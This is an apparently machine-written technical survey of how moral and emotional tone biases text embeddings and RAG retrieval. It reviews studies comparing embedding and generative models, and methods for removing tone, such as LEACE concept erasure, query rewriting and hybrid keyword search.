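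That may be acceptable for a system that checks a few documents an hour. On the 990,000 harmless messages in the example above, it would mean about 29,000 false alarms. We also cannot tell from an average over clean texts whether distressing ones have a higher false alarm rate. If a service's users suddenly became anxious, perhaps during an outage, the average embedding could drift even though nobody was misusing the service.

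### Checking answers against sources

Some systems use embeddings to check whether an answer agrees with its source, and accept the answer if the two are similar enough. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, give an example of how this can fail. They used SONAR, a multilingual embedding model whose vectors a decoder can turn back into text, to compare a long sentence about Fulbright grants with two edited versions:

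| Wording | Cosine similarity with the original |
|---|---|
| "additional funding may be available" (original) | 1.00 |
| "additional funding may very well be available" | 0.96 |
| "additional funding may not be available" | 0.98 |

A check with a threshold of 0.97 would reject the version that agrees with the source and accept the one that contradicts it, because a slight change of emphasis moved the vector more than a reversal of meaning did. This problem is called polarity insensitivity. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate it.

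Kersting and colleagues also ran a larger test on US federal regulations. A language model rewrote thousands of sentences to preserve, contradict or distort their meaning. One method found the pair of neighbouring sentences in the regulations that was most similar to each rewritten pair, and used the cosine distance between the two pairs to accept the rewrite, reject it or leave it undecided. With thresholds set so that the method decided about half of the cases, 99.8% of its rejections were correct. But it caught only 75.1% of the altered pairs it decided on, and wrongly accepted the other 1,185 as faithful.

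The researchers' own method compares the change from one sentence's vector to the next with the changes that usually follow similar sentences in the regulations. It caught 98.6% of the altered pairs, and 97.1% of its rejections were correct. The method lost its advantage in a more realistic test, in which a language model answered questions about the regulations without access to them. Its F1 score was about 84%, compared with 86% for cosine distance. Neither score is impressive, because 714 of the 829 answers were wrong and rejecting every answer would have scored 93%.

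The thresholds did not carry over between collections either. The best cosine distance threshold was 0.20 for answers about the regulations and 0.42 for deciding whether sentences were new to a collection of books.

None of these tests changed tone alone. In one altered example, a dry sentence about trading fees became one about "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances" in which a company can "conjure" a fee. The new method gave it a high score for disagreement, but the rewrite had changed both the rule and the tone, so either could have caused the score. A fairer test would add versions that state the rule correctly in an indignant tone and count how often the check rejects them.

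## Why an embedding model and a generative model can disagree

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produced grammar scores that varied with the morality of the sentence, while the company's generative model GPT-4o mini rated the grammar of the same sentences almost exactly as people did. Chatbots that use retrieval depend on both kinds of model, so it matters whether we can learn anything about one by testing the other.

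### A stored vector and an answer to a question

A generative model receives a text together with a question about it, so it can look for wrong verb endings when asked about grammar and consider the action the text describes when asked about morality. An embedding model usually computes a document's vector before anyone asks a question. The same vector then serves both a patient searching for facts about nausea and a hospital manager searching for complaints.

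Developers can add an instruction to an embedding model's input, but often only to the query. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes models from Alibaba that work this way. An instruction to ignore tone could change the query's vector, but it would not change the vector of an angry document.

*Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu et al., 2022) explains that a generative model typically spreads information about a text over many internal vectors and can use all of them while it writes. An embedding model has to fit everything into one vector, which in Qwen3-Embedding-8B has 4,096 numbers. A generative model can also write out its reasoning before answering, which an ordinary embedding model cannot do.

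### Turning a generative model into an embedding model

Despite these differences, many embedding models start out as generative ones. Developers take a trained network and adapt it in several steps:

1. They decide which tokens can influence each other. In a generative model, a token's vector depends only on the tokens before it (causal attention). Some developers remove this restriction, so that the end of a sentence can affect how the model represents its beginning.
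2. They choose how to get one vector from many, which is called pooling. The model either averages the vectors of all the tokens or uses the vector of a marker at the end of the text, which can draw on everything before it.
3. They may add a layer that converts the result to the required length.
4. They train the network on matching and non-matching texts with a contrastive loss.
5. They may average or otherwise merge the weights from several training runs or stages.

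*Yalda-Embedding* (2026), a paper on a Persian retrieval model, mentions another variant, LLM2Vec, which removes the causal restriction on attention and trains the model to fill in hidden tokens before contrastive training.

The pooling method may make little difference. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025), a small Llama model averaged 53.5% on eight clustering tasks with mean pooling and 53.42% with the last token. Contrastive training matters much more. It more than doubled Gemini's score on a multilingual benchmark.

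A generative model can also influence an embedding model through its training data. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write about 150 million pairs of texts. For the second stage of training, they kept about 12 million pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. If a difference in tone lowers the cosine similarity, this filter would disproportionately remove pairs whose texts differ in tone, although nobody has tested this.

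### What OpenAI, Google and Alibaba disclose

| Embedding model | Generative model it started from | Attention | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cpt-text (2022) | GPT models | Not stated | End marker |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large (2024) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | Gemini, version not stated | In both directions | Average of all tokens |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Qwen3, in three sizes | Causal | End marker |

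OpenAI explained in 2022 how it had built its earlier embedding models from GPT models. Its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) gives the current model's benchmark scores, prices and vector length, but not its size, training data or starting point. OpenAI may have used the same method again, but this is a guess.

OpenAI released text-embedding-3-large in January 2024 and GPT-4o mini that July, so the embedding model can't be an adaptation of the finished GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5, whose ratings did mix morality with grammar, was already in use when the embedding model came out. The disagreement between OpenAI's two models may therefore be partly due to one being older than the other.

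Google discloses more. Kilpatrick and Shah (2025), in *State-of-the-art text embedding via the Gemini API*, describe the first Gemini embedding model as "trained on the Gemini model itself", and Shanbhogue and colleagues also start from Gemini, but neither source gives the Gemini version. Cho and colleagues probably tested gemini-embedding-001, which Choi (2025), in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*, calls Google's first Gemini Embedding text model. Cho and colleagues may instead have used the older embedding-001, and no published evidence shows that its embeddings came from a Gemini model.

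An embedding model and a generative model with the same brand may therefore have different base models. Of the three suppliers, only Alibaba discloses enough for outsiders to compare an embedding model with the generative model it came from.

### How generative models rated the same sentences

Cho and colleagues asked generative models to rate the MoralGrammar68 sentences for morality and for grammaticality, using almost the same instructions that people had received. Each prompt contained ten randomly chosen sentences, and the researchers averaged the ratings over many prompts. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, gives these correlations:

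| Rater | Own morality and grammaticality ratings | Own grammaticality ratings and people's |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The last three differed significantly from people. For example, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave a grammar score of 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water, although that sentence contains a small error as printed.

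The three models that mixed grammar with morality were also the three worst at rating grammar. A model that can't judge grammar well may fall back on a general impression of good or bad. The embeddings' grammatical directions also tracked grammar poorly and morality strongly. But the table has only a few models, and if morality influences a model's grammar ratings, that alone would make them agree less with people's.

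A later version of the paper covers about 30 models. Morality and grammaticality ratings correlated significantly in 11 of them, all open-weight, at 0.29 to 0.48. Morality affected price estimates in 19 models, with significant correlations of 0.24 to 0.89. Two of those 19, GPT-5.4 nano (0.46) and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (0.28), are closed. Larger models from the same two families were not among the 19, and neither were some open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and both sizes of GPT-OSS. Whether a model is open or closed therefore does not determine whether morality affects its price estimates.

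### Evidence from inside the models

Cho and colleagues read the internal vectors of three open-weight models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B). At each layer, they computed a direction for each property, morality and grammaticality, from 48 pairs of contrasting sentences, then measured the test sentences' positions along it. In all three models, the moral and grammatical positions were strongly correlated at several layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation peaked at 0.75 at layer 21, where a sentence's grammatical position depended on both its morality and its errors.

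The results in the appendix are less clear. From layer 3 to layer 30 of Gemma-2 9B, the grammatical direction responded significantly to morality but not to grammatical errors, as it did in most of the middle layers of Mistral-Small 24B. The same failure made the embedding results hard to interpret, but here it occurred with directions built from sentences instead of phrases such as "well written". In the last layers of both models, the direction also responded to errors.

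For price, moral and economic positions correlated positively in the early layers of all three models and negatively in the middle layers, reaching −0.80 in Qwen2.5 7B. A researcher's choice of layer can therefore reverse the conclusion, and picking the highest correlation out of 28 to 42 layers exaggerates the effect. Users of an embedding model don't have this choice, because they see only its final vector.

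Correlations can't show whether a model uses a direction when it rates a sentence, so the researchers also altered the internal vectors while the model worked. If x is an internal vector and d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1, the altered vector is:

x′ = x − α(d · x)d

Setting α = 1 removes the moral component, and setting α = 2 reverses it. In some layers of Qwen2.5 7B, both changes brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's. Altering the moral direction also raised the correlation between the model's economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to a peak of 0.55. Information about morality was therefore interfering with the other ratings, at least in this model.

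### Before and after instruction tuning

A generative model first learns to predict text and is then trained to follow instructions, a stage called instruction tuning. Cho and colleagues compared the internal vectors of the same three models before and after this stage to find out where the mixing comes from. Moral positions were already correlated with grammatical and economic ones before instruction tuning. An embedding model that starts from such a network could inherit the overlap even if its developers never train it to follow instructions or please users.

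The effect of instruction tuning varied by model. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations before and after tuning were statistically indistinguishable. In Mistral-Small 24B, the largest reported differences were 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. Since a correlation lies between −1 and 1, a difference above 1 means that the two versions had correlations of opposite sign at that layer. Instruction tuning can evidently rearrange these directions considerably, and contrastive training might too. However, the study did not compare an open generative model with an embedding model made from it.

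### The effect of reasoning step by step

Cho and colleagues also changed the prompts for the models whose ratings had shown a significant link with morality. They added definitions of each property, gave examples with ratings, or told the model to reason step by step before scoring:

| Prompt | Grammar: models with a significant link | Grammar: average correlation | Price: models with a significant link | Price: average correlation |
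|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 of 11 | 0.37 | 19 of 19 | 0.54 |
| With definitions | 6 of 11 | 0.28 | 5 of 19 | 0.21 |
| With examples | 10 of 11 | 0.53 | 16 of 19 | 0.51 |
| Step by step | 0 of 11 | 0.10 | 4 of 19 | 0.18 |

Reasoning nearly removed the effect on grammar. In most models it also largely removed the effect on price, with the correlation falling from 0.76 to −0.03 in Qwen3 14B and from 0.46 to 0.17 in GPT-5.4 nano. In the other four models, the correlation stayed between 0.51 and 0.80, and in Gemma-2 27B it rose from 0.56 to 0.69.

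The test included only models that showed a strong effect at the start, so some would probably have shown a weaker effect the second time by chance. Chance can't explain most of the drop, since prompts with examples raised the grammar correlation in 10 of the same 11 models. The examples may have contributed to that increase, because the one with the highest grammar rating describes children playing happily in a garden, which is pleasant as well as correct.

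The definition of price included an instruction to disregard moral and emotional connotations, which was enough to remove the significant link in 14 of 19 models. A model that reasons can go further by listing a sentence's errors and basing its score on the list. A retriever that compares stored vectors cannot do either for the documents. Good behaviour from a generative model that reasons is therefore weak evidence about the embedding model used with it.

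### Do closed models override a hidden conflation?

Cho and colleagues suggest that the underlying representations of the newer closed generative models may still contain the conflation they saw in the OpenAI and Google embeddings, with later processing overriding it in the answer.

A model's ratings can differ from what its internal representations suggest. In the last layer of Mistral-Small 24B, the morality of a sentence clearly affected its position along the grammatical direction, yet morality influenced the model's ratings no more than it influenced people's. The step-by-step results also show that the same weights can produce ratings with or without the effect. This evidence from open models supports the idea better than the embeddings do, because it covers both the internal representations and the ratings of the same model.

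For the closed models, however, the two measurements are hard to compare. The generative models answered a question about grammar and saw ten sentences at once, so they could judge one against another. The embedding models processed each sentence alone, and comparing that sentence's vector with descriptions of good and bad grammar hardly measured grammar. These differences could produce the disagreement without any hidden conflation.

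Comparing a text's embedding with the embeddings of descriptions can work when the embedding represents the property strongly. Neelakantan and colleagues classified film reviews by whether their vectors were closer to the vector for "positive" or for "negative", with 88.1% accuracy. A linear classifier trained on the same embeddings reached 95.7%. The method's success with sentiment doesn't carry over to grammar.

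The price results also fit the hidden-conflation account poorly. If ratings were a cleaned-up version of what the embeddings contain, any link with morality in the ratings should also appear in the embeddings. But for OpenAI's models, the link was clear in the ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 nano and almost absent from the embeddings. These results don't refute the account, because the economic direction in the embeddings was a weak measure and the models may not share a base. They do show that the link with morality can be stronger in either the ratings or the embeddings.

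Qwen3 would allow a fairer comparison, because Alibaba built Qwen3-Embedding-8B from the 8B version of Qwen3. Researchers could build directions from matched correct and incorrect sentences in the last layer of both models, then test how strongly morality affects them. If the effect were equally strong in both, it probably came from the generative model. If it were much stronger in the embedding model, contrastive training would be the more likely cause. Researchers could then ask the generative model for ratings to see whether the effect also appears in its answers.

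The Qwen3 rerankers come from the same base models, but they read the instruction, query and document together and score relevance from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. This gives them a question to answer as they read the document, which an embedding model doesn't have, but the 8B reranker still favoured arguments on the wrong side in the stance experiment.

### When the two models work together

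In a RAG system, the retriever's errors limit what the generative model can do. Suppose that the right passage reaches the model for 90% of calm questions and 75% of distressed ones, and that the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the passage and never otherwise:

| Question | Passage retrieved | Correct when the passage is present | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
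| Distressed | 75% | 95% | 71.3% |

A developer who tested the generative model alone, with the right passage already in the prompt, would measure 95% for both kinds of question and conclude that distress has no effect. (Real models can answer some questions from memory, which would narrow the gap.)

Even when the right passage is present, the two models may disagree about which passages matter. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), using two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, and three generative models. For each question, they gave the generative model the top ten passages and recorded its answer. They then removed different combinations of passages to calculate how much each passage contributed to the probability of the words in that answer.

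The table shows how often the retriever's top passage was outside the generative model's top three, and how often the passage that the generative model relied on most was outside the retriever's top three:

| Question set | Retriever | Generative model | Retriever's top passage little used | Most-used passage ranked low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | DRAGON | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| PopQA | Arctic Embed 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 83.0% |
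| PopQA | DRAGON | Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 38.5% |
| QAMPARI | DRAGON | Gemma 3 12B | 41.0% | 38.0% |
| QAMPARI | DRAGON | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0% | 15.0% |

With ten passages, two unrelated rankings would give about 70% in both columns. Llama's use of passages on PopQA therefore had no visible connection with the retriever's order, while Qwen's use on QAMPARI, where each question has several answers, followed it fairly closely. The agreement depended on the combination of models and questions, since on PopQA Qwen2.5 7B matched DRAGON's order about as little as Llama did.

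Low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. If several passages contain the answer, it hardly matters which one the generative model uses. The generative model may also correct a poor ranking by using a helpful passage that the embedding model ranked eighth. When Randl and colleagues mixed five retrieved passages with five random ones, the generative models tended to rely on the retrieved passages, whether those came first or last in the prompt.

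To summarise the agreement in one number, the researchers count a passage as used if its share of the total contribution is at least one and a half times what an equal split would give, which is 15% for ten passages. Their measure, WARG, is:

WARG = (average retrieval score of used passages − average score of unused passages) / (largest value this difference could have)

The largest value is the one that would result if the model had used the same number of passages from the top of the list. In an invented example, four passages about metformin have retrieval scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50, and the generative model uses only one:

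| Passage used | Difference in average scores | WARG |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.70 − 0.63 = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | −1.00 |

Answers that contained the correct text were more than twice as likely to have a high WARG as a low one on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI. Easy questions might produce both good rankings and good answers, so this association doesn't show that better agreement would improve the answers. WARG also covers only the passages that the retriever returned. If the fourth passage in the example contained the answer but tone kept it out of the results, the model might use the first passage instead, and WARG could still be a perfect 1.

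The study examined which words the retrievers relied on, but it did not vary tone. Nouns and names made up more than 70% of the most influential words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON, while other parts of speech usually made up about 10% or less each. Adjectives and adverbs carry much of a text's tone, so tone may have had little effect on these retrievers. However, the questions were short and factual, and the passages came largely from reference and news sources, which contain few angry or frightened words.

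To find out where tone causes an error in a RAG system, a developer would have to test calm and distressed versions of the same question and record whether the system retrieved the right passage, whether the generative model used it, and whether the answer was correct. If the passage is missing only for the distressed version, a better generative model is unlikely to help unless it can answer without the passage or search again.

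## Removing or controlling tone in embeddings

Developers can reduce the effect of tone without retraining the embedding model by editing its vectors, changing the query, or changing how the system scores documents. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on other properties, such as language, source and gender, so the evidence that they would work for tone is indirect.

### Subtracting the tone direction

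If v is a direction of length 1 that tracks tone, a developer can remove the part of a vector x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

In the invented three-number example, the angry document about metformin was (0.90, 0.44, 0.50), where the third number stood for anger. Subtracting the anger component leaves (0.90, 0.44, 0), which is the neutral document's vector. The angry document's cosine with the calm query then rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

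A search system can get almost the same result by removing the tone direction v from the query alone. The edited query q′ is perpendicular to v, so q′ · d = q′ · d′ for every document, and the stored vectors don't need to change. Documents with strong tone still score slightly lower, because tone takes up part of a fixed-length vector and leaves less for everything else. Dividing each score by √(1 − (d · v)²) corrects this and requires storing only one extra number per document.

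If v also captures some subject matter, subtracting v removes that too. A single direction may also miss part of the property. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers removed a bias direction from word vectors in 2016, and that others later recovered the supposedly removed information from what remained.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses labelled examples, such as embeddings of calm and angry texts, to calculate how to edit embeddings. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every labelled group has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output for the group's average vector, so when those vectors are equal, every group gets the same average output.

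With two groups, subtracting along the difference between their averages already achieves this. LEACE achieves it with a smaller change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. P picks out the part correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction.

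Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The second measures the severity of a patient's symptoms, and the first is 0.8 × severity + 0.6 × anger. Severity and anger are unrelated, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Method | First number afterwards | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 0 | 1.00 |
| LEACE | 0.8 × severity | 0.36 |

Both methods stop linear classifiers from detecting anger, but plain subtraction also discards the severity information in the first number. LEACE uses the second number to calculate how much of the first is due to anger, and subtracts only that. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit with the same guarantee changes the vectors less, measured by average squared distance.

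In a test of LEACE, removing gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies reduced the accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's occupations only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often it recognised women's and men's occupations fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

The guarantee suits search well because a query's vector acts like the weights of a linear classifier. If angry and calm documents have the same average vector, they also have the same average dot product with every query. These averages cover the whole collection, so angry posts about metformin could still score lower than calm ones if angry posts about another subject scored higher. Rescaling the edited vectors to length 1 can also bring back a small difference between the averages.

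### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

A nonlinear classifier, such as a neural network or a random forest, can sometimes separate groups of texts even when their average embeddings are the same. Suppose that calm texts have a tone value of 0, joyful texts +1 and angry texts −1, with equally many joyful and angry texts. If the labels were "calm" and "emotional", both groups would average 0 and LEACE would change nothing. A classifier that squared the tone value would still separate them perfectly.

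Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. They apply a version of LEACE, then learn which dimensions to discard to make the groups hard to tell apart. On a similar set of biographies, a neural network's accuracy at identifying gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. But accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%, because the method kept only 150 dimensions.

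In a second test, closer to tone, the researchers removed signs of African American English from embeddings of tweets, and the accuracy of a sentiment classifier fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Belrose and colleagues suspect that reliably removing all nonlinear information without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

### Erasing source and language from documents

Fan and colleagues applied LEACE to collections in which documents with the same subject came from different sources or were in different languages. They tested ten embedding models on US policy documents, summaries of court cases and news articles. Some tests grouped documents by policy topic and measured purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their group. In others, each document had to retrieve its counterpart about the same case or event as the top result (recall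 at 1). These are some of the results:

| Documents | Property erased | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and newspaper articles | Source | GIST-small | Purity | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Case summaries from Oyez and Wikipedia | Source | E5-base | Recall at 1 | 0.371 | 0.737 |
| Swiss cases in German and Italian | Language | E5-large | Recall at 1 | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss cases in German and Italian | Language | MiniLM | Recall at 1 | 0.003 | 0.023 |

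MiniLM gained little in the last test, presumably because it represents German and Italian poorly, and erasing distracting information from its vectors cannot add meaning they lack.

To check whether erasure harmed other tasks, the researchers applied edits learned from the policy documents and court cases to two of the models, then tested them on legal search, news search and sentence similarity. No score fell by more than 0.009, but none of these tasks depended on the erased property. Erasing tone would probably harm sentiment classification much more.

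Erasing tone will probably bring smaller gains than erasing language. Erasure helped most when a single direction accounted for much of the variation among the vectors, and that direction's share of the variation had a correlation of 0.79 with the improvement in recall. Language often accounts for much of the variation in a multilingual collection, but tone probably seldom does. The tests also compared documents with other documents. Fan and colleagues suggest that short queries may benefit less, and note that an earlier study of multilingual search had mixed results with LEACE.

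Tone often correlates with subject. If posts about side effects are angrier than posts about doses, an edit trained on them to remove anger would also remove part of the difference between the two subjects. Training the edit on calm and angry versions of the same texts would reduce this risk.

### Erasure without labels

Many collections have no labels for tone. Kiepura, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, tested three ways to find an unwanted property from the vectors alone:

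- removing the direction along which the vectors vary most;
- sorting the vectors into clusters and giving LEACE the clusters as labels;
- training a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each vector into a few of many learned features, and giving LEACE the features most closely related to the clusters.

The table gives results for the E5-small model on two of the six collections. "Detectability" is the AUC of a linear classifier trained to identify the language or source, where 0.5 is chance level. "Recall" is the share of counterparts found in the top ten results.

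| Method | Swiss cases in three languages: detectability | Swiss cases: recall | US cases from three sources: detectability | US cases: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.999 | 0.492 | 0.999 | 0.626 |
| Largest direction | 0.906 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.721 |
| Clusters | 0.577 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.615 | 0.916 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| True labels | 0.577 | 0.969 | 0.615 | 0.800 |

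Clustering the Swiss cases worked as well as using the true labels because the clusters matched the three languages. Removing only the largest direction did worse because one direction cannot separate three languages. Removing two directions lowered detectability to 0.634 and raised recall to 0.968.

Widening the edit doesn't help much if it targets the wrong property. With MiniLM, the clusters of US cases were almost unrelated to the source, and using them raised recall only from 0.697 to 0.715, compared with 0.749 using the true labels. Targeting the wrong property would be the main danger with tone, since texts usually cluster by subject, and erasing that would remove what the user is searching for. Labelling a sample of texts for tone, by hand or with a language model, is much safer.

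The results also confirm that LEACE leaves nonlinear information behind. Even with the true labels, a small neural network could identify the language of the Swiss cases with an AUC of 0.923 and the source of the US cases with 0.880. Recall still improved greatly, so search can benefit from an edit that only partly hides a property. But when Kiepura and colleagues applied the broad autoencoder edits to unrelated legal search tasks, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 0.007 to 0.020.

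Neither this study nor the one by Fan and colleagues removed moral or emotional tone. Kiepura and colleagues list writing style among the properties they did not explore.

### Reversing morality in a generative model

In the closest experiment on moral content, Cho and colleagues altered the internal vectors of generative models. Subtracting the moral component once removes it (single ablation), and subtracting it twice reverses it (double ablation).

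Double ablation made Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings more accurate, but it also damaged the model's moral judgement. On a separate set of 464 moral scenarios, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. Ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change, so the edit had not disrupted the model's ratings in general.

Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction (double ablation) because setting it to zero (single ablation) did not reliably change the model's moral ratings. They aren't certain why, but suggest that the model may represent morality strongly or in several places at once. If other directions also carry moral information, the model can still use them after one is set to zero, whereas reversing that direction makes it contradict the others. The remaining correlation of 0.68 fits this explanation, since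 a model that relied only on the reversed direction should have given good acts low ratings.

Double ablation would be useless in a search index. Reversing the tone component of both query and document leaves their product unchanged:

(−q · v)(−d · v) = (q · v)(d · v)

Reversing the tone direction in both queries and documents would leave every cosine the same. Reversing it only in the documents would be worse, because an angry query would then match pleasant documents. Even for generative models, Cho and colleagues do not recommend suppressing morality as a fix, because it could have many other harmful effects.

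### Adding context to the text

Another approach is to state in the text that a property is unknown or irrelevant. *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) tested this on 19 models that are now old. Uriot embedded sentences about people with various occupations and checked whether the embeddings were closer to those of male or female words, then added a sentence saying the person's gender was unknown.

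The models represented statements that specified a gender much better than neutral ones, which none of them represented well. Adding that the person was a woman moved the sentences towards the female words in nearly every model. Adding that the gender was unknown often did the same, when it should have had a balancing effect. An instruction to ignore anger might similarly move a query towards angry texts, because it mentions anger. Newer models follow instructions better, but a developer should test such an instruction before relying on it.

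Uriot's solution for search was to run a female and a male version of the query and merge the results. In a small demonstration, this found all 15 relevant passages, while a neutral query limited to ten results missed some. The same method could be applied to tone by searching with a calm and an emotional version of the question. This could help if the retriever ranks documents higher when their tone matches the query's, but not if it ranks emotional documents lower for every query.

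### Rewriting the query

Many RAG systems already use a language model to rewrite queries. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how this rewriting affects retrievers' preferences for short documents, early answers, repeated names and exact word matches. They tested six retrievers on pairs of documents that both contained the answer, and measured each preference with a t-statistic. Simple rewriting lowered the average size of the t-statistic from 8.72 to 4.02, a drop of 54%.

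Much of this improvement may not be real, because a t-statistic also falls when scores become noisier. With 200 pairs, an average difference of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02 give t ≈ 7.1. If rewriting doubles the standard deviation, t drops to 3.5 even though the average difference is unchanged. Goyal and colleagues found signs of added noise. After simple rewriting, the scores depended more on where the answer appeared in the document and how often the query's words recurred.

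In a harder test, a document without the answer had all four favoured features, and the competing document had the answer. The table gives the share of cases in which each retriever chose correctly:

| Query | RetroMAE | Contriever | CoCoDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Simple rewrite | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| HyDE | 2.8% | 4.0% | 20.0% |

With HyDE, a language model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the system searches with that passage's embedding. HyDE did better than simple rewriting in this test, but it nearly doubled CoCoDR's average t-statistic on the individual preferences, so its effect depends on the retriever.

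Goyal and colleagues did not test tone, but they distinguish preferences that arise from comparing a query with a document from preferences built into the document's vector. Tone could produce both kinds. Rewriting a frightened question calmly should reduce any tendency to match it with frightened posts, but it cannot remove a disadvantage built into those posts' vectors, which would affect every search. HyDE might add to that disadvantage if it generates a passage that reads like an encyclopedia.

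Rewriting a query to remove its tone can also drop useful details. For example, "I'm terrified, I can't keep water down" expresses fear but also describes a symptom that changes the right answer. A system can reduce this risk by searching with both the original and the rewritten query.

### Adding keyword search

A system can also combine embeddings with keyword search:

score = (1 − w) × embedding score + w × keyword score

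The system first puts the keyword and embedding scores on the same scale, and w sets the weight of the keyword score. The keyword score helps most when the query contains a distinctive term such as "metformin". But emotional words also count as keywords, and BM25 ranked some writing styles well above others when questions were passionate, so it would make sense to remove emotional words from the keyword query. Keyword search also doesn't detect stance, and adding it to a retriever tuned for stance brought back some arguments for the wrong side.

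### Separate scores for topic and tone

A system can also keep tone as a separate score. Let t(d) = d · v, which is negative for angry documents, and let the application choose a weight λ:

score = cos(q′, d′) + λ × t(d)

A patient looking for facts would use λ = 0, and a hospital manager looking for complaints would use a negative value. In an invented example, the manager searches for poor warnings about side effects:

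| Document | Topic score | Tone score | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = −0.2 | Total at λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm leaflet about side effects | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Angry complaint about missing warnings | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Furious complaint about parking | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

A moderate weight on tone puts the right complaint first, but too much weight raises the parking complaint in the ranking. This resembles the topical collapse in retrievers trained to detect stance. A tone classifier could supply t(d) instead of the projection, which would help if tone doesn't lie along a single direction.

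A 2020 study separated political connotation from what words refer to within the embeddings themselves, which made search results more balanced. This is the most relevant evidence for separating tone from topic in the vectors, but the study used an older kind of embedding, and emotion may not separate from topic as cleanly.

### Search and moderation on one index

Companies may use the same stored vectors for search and for detecting abuse, and erasing tone from them can help one and harm the other. The invented moderation classifier described earlier used two signs, an attack and an unpleasant tone. If 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts have these signs in the same proportions as its training data, the classifier makes these errors before and after it loses the sign of tone:

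| Text | Number | Errors with tone | Errors without tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and unpleasant | 900 | 0 | 180 |
| Harmful but not unpleasant | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless but unpleasant | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless and not unpleasant | 900 | 0 | 180 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 400 |

Erasing tone fixes most of the errors on polite abuse and victims' reports, but it doubles the total number of errors because tone was the better predictor. The results could be worse with real vectors. Attacks are often hostile, so removing everything correlated with tone would also weaken the evidence of an attack.

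The company can avoid this conflict by storing the original vectors and removing tone only when someone searches for facts. Plain subtraction needs an edited query and one extra number per document. With LEACE, the company can also adjust only the query vector, because this gives the same dot-product ranking as editing every document. The abuse classifier would keep using the full vectors, and its developers could reduce false alarms by adding distressing but harmless texts to the training data.

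### Choosing a method

The right choice depends on the task and on where tone affects the score. The audit with matched wording can show whether a retriever favours documents whose tone matches the query or scores emotional documents lower. Repeating the audit after a repair would show whether the repair worked.

| Use | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in calm and emotional documents | Remove tone at search time, using a direction learned from matched texts | Losing content that is correlated with tone |
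| Answering distressed questions from mostly calm documents | Search with the original question and a calm rewrite, then merge the results | Losing symptoms or other details in the rewrite |
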